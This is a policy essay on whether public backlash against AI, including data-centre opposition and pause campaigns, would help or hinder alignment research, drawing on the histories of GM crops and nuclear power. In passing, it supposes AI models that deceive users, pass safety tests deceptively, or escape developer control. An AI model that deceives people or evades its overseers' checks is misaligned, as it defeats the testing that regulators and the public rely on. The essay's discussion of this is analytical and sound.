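Opponents of data centres have already delayed a lot of construction. According to a technology founder's essay, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned projects in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These figures don't show that any frontier model arrived later. A company that loses a site in one county can build in another, and if it runs short of computing power it can serve fewer customers and keep training.

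### Proof of safety as a condition of sale

A proof-of-safety rule would give companies a commercial reason to pay for alignment research. Suppose a new model would earn $500 million a month, but a regulator won't let the developer sell it until the developer shows that the model does not deceive users. Research that provides convincing evidence two months sooner is worth $1 billion to the company. Without the rule, the same research may only delay the launch.

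Public anger has produced rules like this before. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. European law on GM crops has a similar requirement.

But such a rule creates demand for whichever tests the regulator accepts. The EU made seed companies run 90-day rat trials even where its GRACE project concluded that they added nothing. AI regulators could make the same mistake more easily, because nobody yet has a test that would prove a very capable model safe. A strict regulator would therefore approve no such model, which PauseAI would accept, while a lenient one might approve models using tests that a deceptive model could pass.

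A condition of sale also comes too late to prevent some dangers. A company can use a model internally for months before selling it, for example to help build the next one. People who worry about loss of control therefore usually want the condition to apply to training as well.

### Cover for cautious staff and money for independent testers

Employees often know about a danger before anyone outside the company does, but they can lose their jobs and friends for speaking up. A sympathetic public makes speaking up easier. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google announced that June that it would not renew the contract. Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits the employees' resistance for that decision.

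OpenAI provides a case closer to alignment work. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI said it would not enforce the agreements. Embarrassing press coverage was enough to change the policy without a mass campaign. A more hostile public would presumably make such coverage more damaging, although this case doesn't show by how much.

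EU grants for GM safety research rose sharply after the backlash against the crops began, which gives some support to the hope that a backlash against AI would bring public money for alignment work. But governments can also fund this work without a backlash. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Officials and experts drove both decisions. Public support may matter more later, when a government looking for savings decides whether to keep paying.

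### Harrison's study of the GM protests

In 2023, Charlie Harrison studied whether protesters could win a pause in AI development, using the European campaign against GM crops as the main comparison. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature about GM crops and surveyed six historians who knew the subject. The work on AI was much thinner, with about ten hours spent on research into protest movements, and Harrison was less confident about it. Harrison also disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

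Harrison examined whether protests could lead the United States to pause AI development unilaterally within about five years, and found several reasons to think they could. Europeans disliked GM crops before the campaign against them took off, and Americans were already worried about AI. Small protests against GM crops were enough to attract attention in the 1990s, and Harrison found none that drew tens of thousands of people. The BBC and Time likewise covered a small demonstration at University College London in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke there.

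Harrison also expected protests to turn opinion against AI by making press coverage more negative, and thought the tone of coverage mattered more than the amount. This part of the argument is doubtful, because Gaskell's research on GM coverage found that the amount mattered more than the tone.

The comparison of lobbying budgets is out of date. American biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and Harrison doubted that AI companies were spending at that rate in 2023. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a single network of political funds backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, now claims to have raised $140 million.

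Harrison was doubtful mainly because AI protesters lacked political allies. Politicians in several European governments sympathized with opponents of GM crops, but in 2023 no party in power wanted to pause AI. Harrison thought this outweighed all the reasons for optimism.

Harrison thought protests could make milder rules look reasonable even if they failed to win a pause. Harrison's example is Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that demanded net-zero British emissions by 2025. The government later adopted a target of 2050. This is weak evidence, because ministers had asked their climate advisers about a net-zero date in October 2018, before the group's first large protests.

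### Allies the campaigners lacked in 2023

AI campaigners now have allies inside the industry, which opponents of GM crops never had at Monsanto. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

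Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

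The law would create direct demand for alignment work, because companies would need evidence to show the evaluators and the government. It would give researchers much less time than PauseAI wants. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the proposed wait would add only two or three months each time a much stronger model appeared. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. Sacks may be right that large companies could bear the costs more easily than small ones. The testing could still be useful, just as EFSA's assessments still have value even though big seed companies can most easily afford them.

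It is hard to say how much public hostility contributed to either proposal. The employees work with these models and might have written the same letter even if the public had been indifferent. Company leaders have their own reasons to want a rule that also slows their competitors. The backlash may influence whether Congress acts on the proposals more than it influenced the decision to make them.

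Some politicians have also taken up the extinction argument. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, a month before he announced the bill to halt data centre construction, and has since called for a pause on advanced AI. In Britain, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 MPs and peers from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

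But Harrison's doubt was about allies in power, and less has changed there. Sanders's bills still face a president who promotes data centres. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that the British government wants to lead on AI regulation but is struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

### Which harms move people to act

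In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published the most direct evidence on what would mobilise the public. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. The scores below come from the essay on extinction risk. They compare the harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people acted.

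| Harm that people read about | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Loss of jobs | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of all participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the researchers did not assign people to be angry, so angry people may simply be readier to sign petitions. People were more willing to act on harms already happening and on harms to others they felt responsible for.

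*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest themes in that test, but in the British trial jobs came well behind the environment. Campaigners can therefore be fairly confident that extinction is the weakest message, but less sure which message works best.

The essay compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. Social Change Lab had warned in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to Mobilize People on AI Risk Experimental Message Testing*, that messages that work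 in an experiment may not mobilise people outside it.

The extinction argument persuades some people who listen to it at length. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about Soares's book. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would kill or severely disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 percent. The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, and Soares was studying the effect of his own book. The survey measured beliefs, and people who believe a disaster is likely may still do nothing about it.

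### Whether anger about jobs and electricity reduces the risk

The trial creates a problem for people who hope a backlash will improve safety. The harms that move the public most have little to do with losing control of AI, so a large movement could win everything it asked for without advancing alignment work. Refusing a data centre over its water use would not make any model less deceptive, and a law that compensates workers who lose their jobs would not require anyone to test a model.

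Supporters reply that opposition to AI over one harm spreads to others. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer, "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says worries about jobs, children and data centres all stem from one problem, a few billionaires who answer to nobody. On this view, people who organise against a data centre learn to distrust AI companies in general, and politicians who want their votes look for other ways to restrain those companies. The resulting rules on testing, incident reports and outside inspection could also apply to dangerous models.

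Experiments offer limited support. In an online study of AI and energy use, the economist Abel Brodeur found that negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies for AI-enabled technology. So worry about energy can change people's views on policy, but supporting regulation in general is very different from demanding alignment tests. In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This suggests that the two kinds of worry do not compete for attention, but it does not show that worry about jobs turns into worry about control.

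Laws can also grow beyond the harm that prompted them. Molly Russell, a British teenager, died in 2017 after seeing a stream of material about self-harm on social media, and her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act of 2023. The Act covers far more than self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But it still deals with harmful content, not with models that escape their developers' control. The essay's author relies on this example but concedes that the overlap with frontier safety is the least proven part of the argument.

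Facial recognition is a less encouraging case. San Francisco barred its city agencies from using the technology in May 2019, months before Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit, was wrongfully arrested after an algorithm misidentified him. A June 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence mistakenly says that his arrest led activists to win the ban. The article also argued that protests over particular AI harms had stayed local and had not joined into a wider movement. Opposition to data centres has since become national, but the local measures it has won still concern buildings.

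The best example of spillover is the Senate's 2025 vote to let states keep regulating AI. There, anger about ordinary harms helped keep California's law on catastrophic risk possible, although specialists still had to write it.

Sanders's moratorium bill would link ordinary harms and safety more closely by requiring that both be addressed before construction restarts. But supporters who care mainly about their electricity bills would have little reason to insist on the safety condition if Congress offered to drop it.

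## The case that a backlash would harm alignment work

Anton Leicht, who studies AI politics at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects Congress to drop safety conditions in this way. Leicht takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously and wants developers to report on their safety work and submit to outside audits. But Leicht thinks a popular movement would make such rules harder to get and would damage the standing of the experts who design them.

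### Why a movement would drift away from safety

Leicht argues in the 2025 essay that people join a movement for a broad idea and a specific demand, and judge its success by whether it wins the demand. Leaders who change the demand look like traitors. The campaign to take Britain out of the European Union united people with very different grievances because it had one fixed goal. But AI rules have to change to stay useful. For example, a rule that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power misses a model that gets its ability from extra computing while it answers.

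AI campaigners can't easily show their members that an old demand has stopped working, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners can move on from seat belts to speed limits because deaths are easy to count. Members who joined over jobs or the power of technology companies have clearer goals, and Leicht expects them to take over the movement. Politicians could then satisfy it with a law that punishes technology companies but does nothing about dangerous models.

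Organising a movement could also devalue the public support that already exists. Politicians listen to a few thousand callers because they assume many quieter voters agree. If opponents can show that safety funders recruited the callers, politicians may discount everyone else who calls about AI. Leicht prefers narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

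Part of this argument no longer applies, because the largest campaign against AI grew out of local disputes and safety groups didn't build it. In February 2026 the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real* that opponents of data centres were worried about local effects and not about AI. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sympathise with the campaign in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), but worry that it distracts people from the growing power of AI companies. The campaign began with electricity bills, so it can't have drifted away from alignment, but Leicht was right about which grievances would dominate.

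Developers can also settle those grievances with money, without making any model safer. *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (Salo, 2026) describes a pledge the White House arranged, under which developers pay their fair share of energy, water and grid costs. Three Republican governors joined it in July.

The best counterexample to the drift argument is ControlAI's success in using the extinction argument with British politicians. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) reports that the group briefed more than 150 lawmakers and won the support of 112. But this was lobbying by a few people who agreed with one another, so it does not show that a mass movement could keep to the same message.

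### How Leicht's position changed in 2026

Leicht makes a narrower version of his main argument in *Press Play To Continue*, published in March 2026, which criticises the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt data centre construction. People who dislike AI for different reasons can unite to block a law, as they did when the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws, but writing a law forces them to choose between their aims. Groups worried about jobs or the environment have more voters behind them than groups worried about extinction, so Leicht expects negotiators to give up the safety provisions first. An international treaty would take years, and politicians would want a victory before the next election.

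*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that this requires safety advocates to have just enough influence to popularise a pause but too little to shape it. It argues that a pause is such a large demand that Congress would pass one only if many politicians feared extinction themselves, and that those politicians would want the pause to be effective. This is a good answer for a halt to all frontier training, but it works less well for a halt to construction, which many communities have adopted without holding any particular view about extinction.

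In response, Leicht agreed that a movement against AI would happen anyway, but still objected to attaching extinction risk to it, because safety advocates could damage their reputation without gaining much control. Later in 2026, Leicht told Jordan Schneider of the podcast ChinaTalk that a coordinated slowdown could be good if companies moved some computing power from training new models to running existing ones, but still rejected an indefinite pause.

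Leicht's *Seductive Salience* (April 2026) advises keeping rules on frontier models out of the public eye for as long as possible, while experts and companies can still compromise. This is clearly less democratic, as Leicht acknowledges. In an earlier exchange, *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*, a reader objected that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about the greatest risk to their families. Leicht answered that people should be free to engage with the issue.

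### Development in other countries

Leicht expects that if the United States alone restricted AI, money, researchers and computing power would move elsewhere, as some GM crop research did when Europe became hostile to it. Any country that refused to join a treaty could offer itself as a haven. Several private companies now lead the field, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht fears that a pause would end these advantages and that governments might secretly lead the next attempt to develop AI.

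*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that a pause gives people time to improve the situation, whoever is ahead when it begins. It also predicts that American security officials would oppose a pause that bound only the United States, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht doubts this, because a movement strong enough to win 60 senators would probably win over the president too.

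AI development is also harder to move than plant breeding. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips. The export ban in the Sanders bill would use the industry's dependence on these two companies. Leicht objects that developers could gather existing chips in other countries and that supply chains move over time. The concentration of chip production would therefore do more to prevent relocation during a pause of one or two years than during a long one, which would give China time to build its own chip industry.

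The claim that restrictions would push frontier development abroad is still a forecast. Leicht mentions reports of new data centres in Australia, but attributes the interest in foreign sites partly to a shortage of American sites with quick access to power. Leicht even welcomes building in friendly democracies, because it would spread control over AI among allies.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

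A law that only barred companies from selling untested models would still let them use those models internally. Outsiders would learn less about the models, but the risks of theft and loss of control would remain. Leicht thinks high unemployment would produce this kind of law, because angry workers would want AI out of their workplaces and would have little reason to care what a company did with it in private.

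This would matter a great deal for alignment work because researchers outside the companies need access to the models they study. Public hostility also gives companies a reason to speak less frankly. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) reports that one of Senator Sanders's popular videos against AI consists largely of clips of AI executives describing its dangers.

Companies keep some of their strongest models private. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire attributes this to fear of misuse and notes that no law required it. The practice is therefore not evidence that a backlash causes secrecy, and the claim that a backlash would make companies more secretive is a forecast.

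Legislators can avoid this problem by writing laws that also cover developers' internal use of their own models. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from such use. However, specialists drafted that law, which is how Leicht thinks such laws should be made.

### Safety as a partisan label

If voters came to see AI safety as one party's cause, the other party could abolish safety programmes when it took power. Something similar happened in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked President Biden's October 2023 order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The backlash did not cause this, because the campaign against data centres had not yet become a national issue. A partisan label can also delay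 a policy without ending it for good. In June 2026 Trump's administration set up its own framework for testing models, after officials became alarmed about AI's hacking abilities.

Some safety advocates share this fear. A comment on *Have we already lost?* warns that politics may become more polarised before the 2028 presidential primaries, with at least one party in favour of AI. YouGov found that liberals have become more worried about human extinction while conservatives have not, which is an early sign of such a split.

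For now, though, politicians in both parties are critical of AI. In *The year tech started losing*, Weigel (2026) reports that the dispute over data centres has turned both Democrats and Republicans into sceptics. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models to federal testing, including for loss of control. Opposition to the construction halt also comes from both parties. According to Leicht, Democratic moderates attacked it within hours as "idiocy" and "China First".

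An experiment across several countries gives another reason to doubt that AI will divide voters in the usual way. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but they also made people less willing to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. Voters might react differently to arguments about extinction than to these economic ones.

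### The attacks of April 2026

Early on 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers" (CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*). The city's development commission had approved a data centre in his district five days earlier, according to Good Morning America. Gibson was unhurt and continued to support the project. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that this was the first violence in the area's disputes over data centres.

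Four days later, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire. Nobody was injured. Police arrested him soon afterwards at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. He was carrying kerosene and an "anti-AI document", according to the federal complaint described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing on 8 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

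Some accounts add a second attack on Altman, but the evidence for it is poor. Police arrested two people over a gunshot outside the house on 12 April, then released them without formal charges (Metro Weekly, 2026). Gizchina reports that OpenAI said there was no sign that anyone had targeted the home.

Critics of the safety movement quickly blamed it for the petrol bomb. The accused had written about "our impending extinction" and posted about 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord server, although PauseAI said he had no role in the group (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the "Doomers" were spreading ideas that had consequences. NonZero Newsletter reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Safety groups condemned the violence. Transformer argued that the field's earlier silence had left room for lobbyists,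 populists and radicalised individuals.

Some evidence therefore supports Leicht's forecast that opponents would blame careful researchers for extremists. There is little sign so far that the blame changed public opinion. Americans' general view of AI hardly changed between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. But Quinnipiac did not ask whether people trusted safety researchers, so its polls could have missed damage to the researchers' reputation.

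### What radical groups do to moderate ones

A movement's extreme wing can help or harm its moderates, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments in which 2,772 people read about campaigns for animal rights or the climate. Reading about a group that used extreme tactics made people more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Extreme goals alone did not have this effect.

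Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to greater support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

But support for a moderate group does not always bring the policies it wants. Omar Wasow found that violent civil rights protests in 1960s America moved white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 election. A lone attacker is also different from an organised wing of a movement, so none of these studies predicts the effect of the petrol bomb.

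Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, provided the public can tell the two apart. Few people know the difference between PauseAI and a research group that tests models, and opponents can point to shared funders. In March 2026 Leicht added that the effect depends on moderates wanting a milder version of what the radicals want, and that no moderate politician wanted a milder pause.

That has since become less true. Amodei's November proposal, which includes a short wait instead of a general pause, looks like the moderate position Leicht could not find, but there is no evidence that the pause campaign made it possible.

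### Regulatory capture and competition with China

Industry critics of the backlash also argue that strict rules would help the largest developers, as David Sacks said of Amodei's plan. If the rules left only two or three developers, alignment researchers would have fewer places to work and fewer companies to ask for access. Legislators can reduce this danger by exempting small companies, as New York did.

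The other argument is that America would lose its lead to China. Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* compares AI with nuclear power and genetic engineering, two technologies it says public fear held back, and warns that countries that adopt AI widely will gain economic and military advantages. If Chinese companies built the most capable models, safety rules and alignment teams in America would have less influence over the most important systems. Leicht argues more narrowly that a treaty pausing only frontier training would restrict something America does better than China, while China continued to improve its chips.

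The companies subject to the rules have an obvious interest in these arguments. Their leaders' political funds are far larger than those of the employee groups calling for stronger oversight, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). McGuire, who also wants America to stay ahead, argues that controls on chips and other technology could protect its lead and leave room for safety rules at home. McGuire thinks resisting all regulation is the greater danger, because public anger will keep building until a crisis forces Congress to write a law in a hurry.

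## How far the comparison with modified crops carries over to AI

The history of GM crops lends some support both to the hope that a backlash would help alignment work and to Leicht's forecast that it would do harm. The strength of that support depends on how closely AI resembles the crops.

Andrew Grotto, a security scholar at Stanford, compared modified crops with AI in 2019 in *Genetically Modified Organisms*, which calls the crops a "precautionary tale" for AI governance. Grotto begins by describing an unnamed technology that promises longer lives and less poverty. Most of the companies behind it are American, science fiction has long made it a villain, and some commentators fear that careless use could cause a global catastrophe. Most of this description fits both modified crops and AI. Grotto also says that most scientists and policy elites consider the technology's products safe, which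 fits AI much less well in 2026.

### Experts who warn

Most scientists did not join the public backlash against GM food. In 2015, the Pew Research Center reported that 88 percent of members of a large American scientific society thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. AI researchers are less reassuring about AI. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 percent. Only about one in seven of the researchers invited took part, and those who were worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

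European ministers who blocked GM crops often had to overrule their own scientific advisers, but a politician who wants to restrict AI can find specialists willing to help write the rules. This difference strengthens the hopeful forecast.

Critics inside an industry can also damage its credibility. In 1976 three nuclear engineers left General Electric and joined the campaign against nuclear power. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, count this among the events that made Americans doubt the nuclear industry. Unlike the campaigners against modified crops, AI campaigners already have allies inside the industry. Harrison warns in *Go Mobilize* that disruptive protests could drive these allies away.

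### A second meeting at Asilomar

Insiders also have their own interests. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risks, brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped.

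Most biologists complied with the voluntary moratorium of 1974. They were mainly academics on public grants with no products to sell, so they lost little by waiting. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) quotes a later warning from Paul Berg, who led that effort, that publicly funded scientists should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. At a reunion at Asilomar in 2000, participants agreed that the original model no longer worked. Scientists' assurances about containment had not calmed the dispute over GM food, which was also about commerce and ethics.

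Blue and Hogan argue that the AI meeting repeated the weaknesses of the first one. The organisers chose the guests and the questions, and the public could only react to the result. Many of those involved also stood to profit from AI. These weaknesses are a good reason to want outside pressure, and they count against Leicht's advice to keep rules on frontier models out of the public eye. The Cambridge review board of the 1970s is an example of what such pressure can add.

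Blue and Hogan's other main complaint is that talk of extinction diverts attention from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect in their experiments.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

In the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz discuss what AI developers could learn from the regulation of gene editing. Alta Charo, a law professor who has advised the US government on biotechnology, distinguishes a hazard from a risk. An accidental change to the wrong gene is a hazard. The risk also depends on how likely that change is to hurt someone, which differs between a laboratory plant and a human patient. The United States therefore regulates the applications of gene editing rather than gene editing itself. Unfamiliar products such as new drugs need approval before sale, while familiar foods can go on sale without it, and regulators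 can withdraw them if a problem appears.

Daniel Kluttz, who oversees sensitive uses of AI at Microsoft, takes the same approach. His team looks closely at a system if it could affect someone's legal position or life chances, injure them, or violate their human rights. This makes sense for software that sorts job applicants but works less well for a frontier model, because one model can serve thousands of purposes and its developer can use it internally before selling it. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to prefer rules on uses to rules on models.

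But in the American system that Charo describes, oversight starts before there is a product. Committees at most universities review planned experiments with recombinant DNA and look for dangers the researchers have missed. These reviews are a better precedent for supervising the training of frontier models than the rules on food or drugs.

AI also started with less supervision. The IRGC, a Swiss-based council on risk governance, notes that officials generally presume new products in the life sciences will need regulation, at least in Europe, but don't presume this about information technology (IRGC, 2018). A backlash against AI could therefore add more oversight than the backlash against modified crops did. There would also be fewer experienced regulators to rely on, so badly designed rules are more likely.

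### What people would have to give up

The backlash against GM crops mostly restricted things Europeans could easily do without, while imports of GM animal feed continued. It also restricted university field trials, which few voters would miss.

Many people would miss AI chatbots, which makes a ban on existing products unlikely. Harrison points out that a halt to training future models would leave people with the ones they already use, so a pause might hurt consumers less than it first appears. A pause would also leave alignment researchers with models to study, which supports the hopeful forecast.

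A town can do without a new data centre even more easily than consumers can do without a future model. Alignment research has few customers who would protest if it stopped. If AI follows the same pattern as modified crops, politicians will protect popular products first, and nothing in that pattern suggests they would protect the research.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The known mistakes with GM crops were expensive, but people could usually correct them, as when companies recalled food containing StarLink maize. The worst fears about AI concern a permanent loss of control. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) draws a similar contrast between AI and nuclear power. American regulators changed their rules after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Fukushima disaster in 2011, whereas people who fear an AI catastrophe expect no second chance. The paper also gives the counterargument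 that most AI failures today are visible and gradual.

Delay is much more valuable when the harm it might prevent can't be undone. Suppose a technology would bring a benefit worth 100 over the next few years but has a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong. If it would do 1,000 worth of harm before regulators withdrew it, the expected loss is 10, much less than the benefit lost by forgoing it. If the harm were permanent and amounted to 100,000, the expected loss would be 1,000, ten times the benefit. So delay could be sensible for a frontier model even though it was a mistake for Golden Rice. But waiting helps only if researchers use the time to reduce the danger, and people disagree enormously about how large the danger is.

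The worst harm from AI could also spread much further than harm from GM crops. Europe kept its fields almost free of GM crops while farmers in the Americas planted them on a vast scale, but a European ban on training dangerous models would not protect Europeans from a model trained elsewhere. This strengthens Leicht's argument against restrictions in a single country and explains why some campaigners want a treaty.

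### Rival countries

Governments fought over GM crops at the World Trade Organization, but they did not think their military strength depended on them. Many officials think AI will affect military power, which gives them a reason to exempt secret or military work from rules that bind everyone else. Outside researchers would then have no access to some of the most dangerous models.

The public may care less about the AI race. In a British survey reported in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, only 38 percent thought it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules. International rivalry may also become more important in gene technology, making it more like AI. Testbiotech (2026) fears that competition between the United States, China and the EU will lead governments to accept the risks of releasing engineered organisms.

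Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit a dangerous technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after both superpowers had become vulnerable to attack and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. An AI treaty that froze an American lead could fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan.

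### Supermarkets, building permits and chips

Opponents of GM crops could apply pressure through a few supermarket chains and grain importers. Harrison gives three reasons why a similar boycott would probably not stop AI development: developers were not building their models for short-term profit, people use AI in too many ways to avoid it, and companies offer many models free. The first reason is weaker than it was in 2023, because businesses now pay large sums for AI, but the other two still apply.

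Campaigners have less power over AI through building permits than they had over GM crops through supermarkets, because a town that rejects a data centre blocks only one site, whereas a chain that rejected GM ingredients kept them out of hundreds of shops. Advanced chips are a better point of control because so few companies can make them, but voters can influence those companies only through national governments.

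EU countries with strict rules on GM crops pulled the whole bloc towards stricter rules. Harrison doubts that American states could do the same for AI, because a developer could move from California to Texas. Local bans on using a model are also hard to enforce. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 400 percent.

Institutions may again matter more than differences in opinion. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* finds little difference between what Americans and Europeans will accept from AI, and a larger gap between elites and everyone else. For now, what campaigners can block supports Leicht's forecast, since local campaigns can stop data centres from being built without making any model safer. A national movement that won controls on chips would have more power over AI than European campaigners ever had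 over seed.

### Speed

The EU approved MON810 maize in 1998, and Spanish farmers still grow it. A slow regulator can keep up with a product that stays in use that long. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, so a halt as long as Europe's, about five years, would cover many generations of models. Even one extra year could be valuable to alignment researchers. But a badly drafted rule would become useless sooner than it would for crops. Hatz suspects that the most relevant historical comparison may change faster than scholars can study it.

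### Nuclear power

The history of nuclear power offers evidence about how a disaster might affect AI. Just Security warns that a single large AI accident could do to AI what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. It cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. Brookings (2016) also calls Three Mile Island a turning point for the American nuclear industry.

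The American nuclear industry was in trouble before the accident in March 1979. Orders for new reactors had fallen from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Koomey and Hultman found that about 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979. Growth in electricity demand had dropped from about 7 percent a year to 3 percent, and some companies had started building with only a tenth of the design finished. Interest rates then reached about 20 percent. Someone who compares construction before and after the accident can easily blame it for a decline that had already begun.

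Countries also reacted very differently to the same nuclear accidents. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger's case study for the research group AI Impacts, compares four countries. France expanded nuclear power without a parliamentary debate and eventually got 70 percent of its electricity from it. American regulators kept tightening their rules, sometimes while companies were already building. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Italy voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl and had closed all four of its plants by 1990.

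The strength of Germany's reaction to the Fukushima accident, like that of the reaction to GM crops, was a poor guide to the harm. Germany decided to phase out its reactors, although the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation. A study that AI Impacts cites estimated that shutting half of Germany's reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

The number of reactors operating worldwide rose only from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. Heninger argues that building fewer reactors also slowed the search for better ones, and that new plants still use basic types developed before 1970. Engineers have since made those types safer, but the slower search is still a warning for alignment work, which also depends on experience with real systems.

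AI companies are in a much stronger position than the nuclear industry was in 1979, because demand for their product is growing quickly. An accident as serious as Three Mile Island might therefore do less to stop them.

### Nanotechnology

In the early 2000s, scientists and officials worried that nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, would provoke a backlash like the one against GM crops. The Conversation describes public protests, a bombing campaign against researchers, and fears that self-copying machines would turn the planet into "gray goo", but no lasting mass opposition followed.

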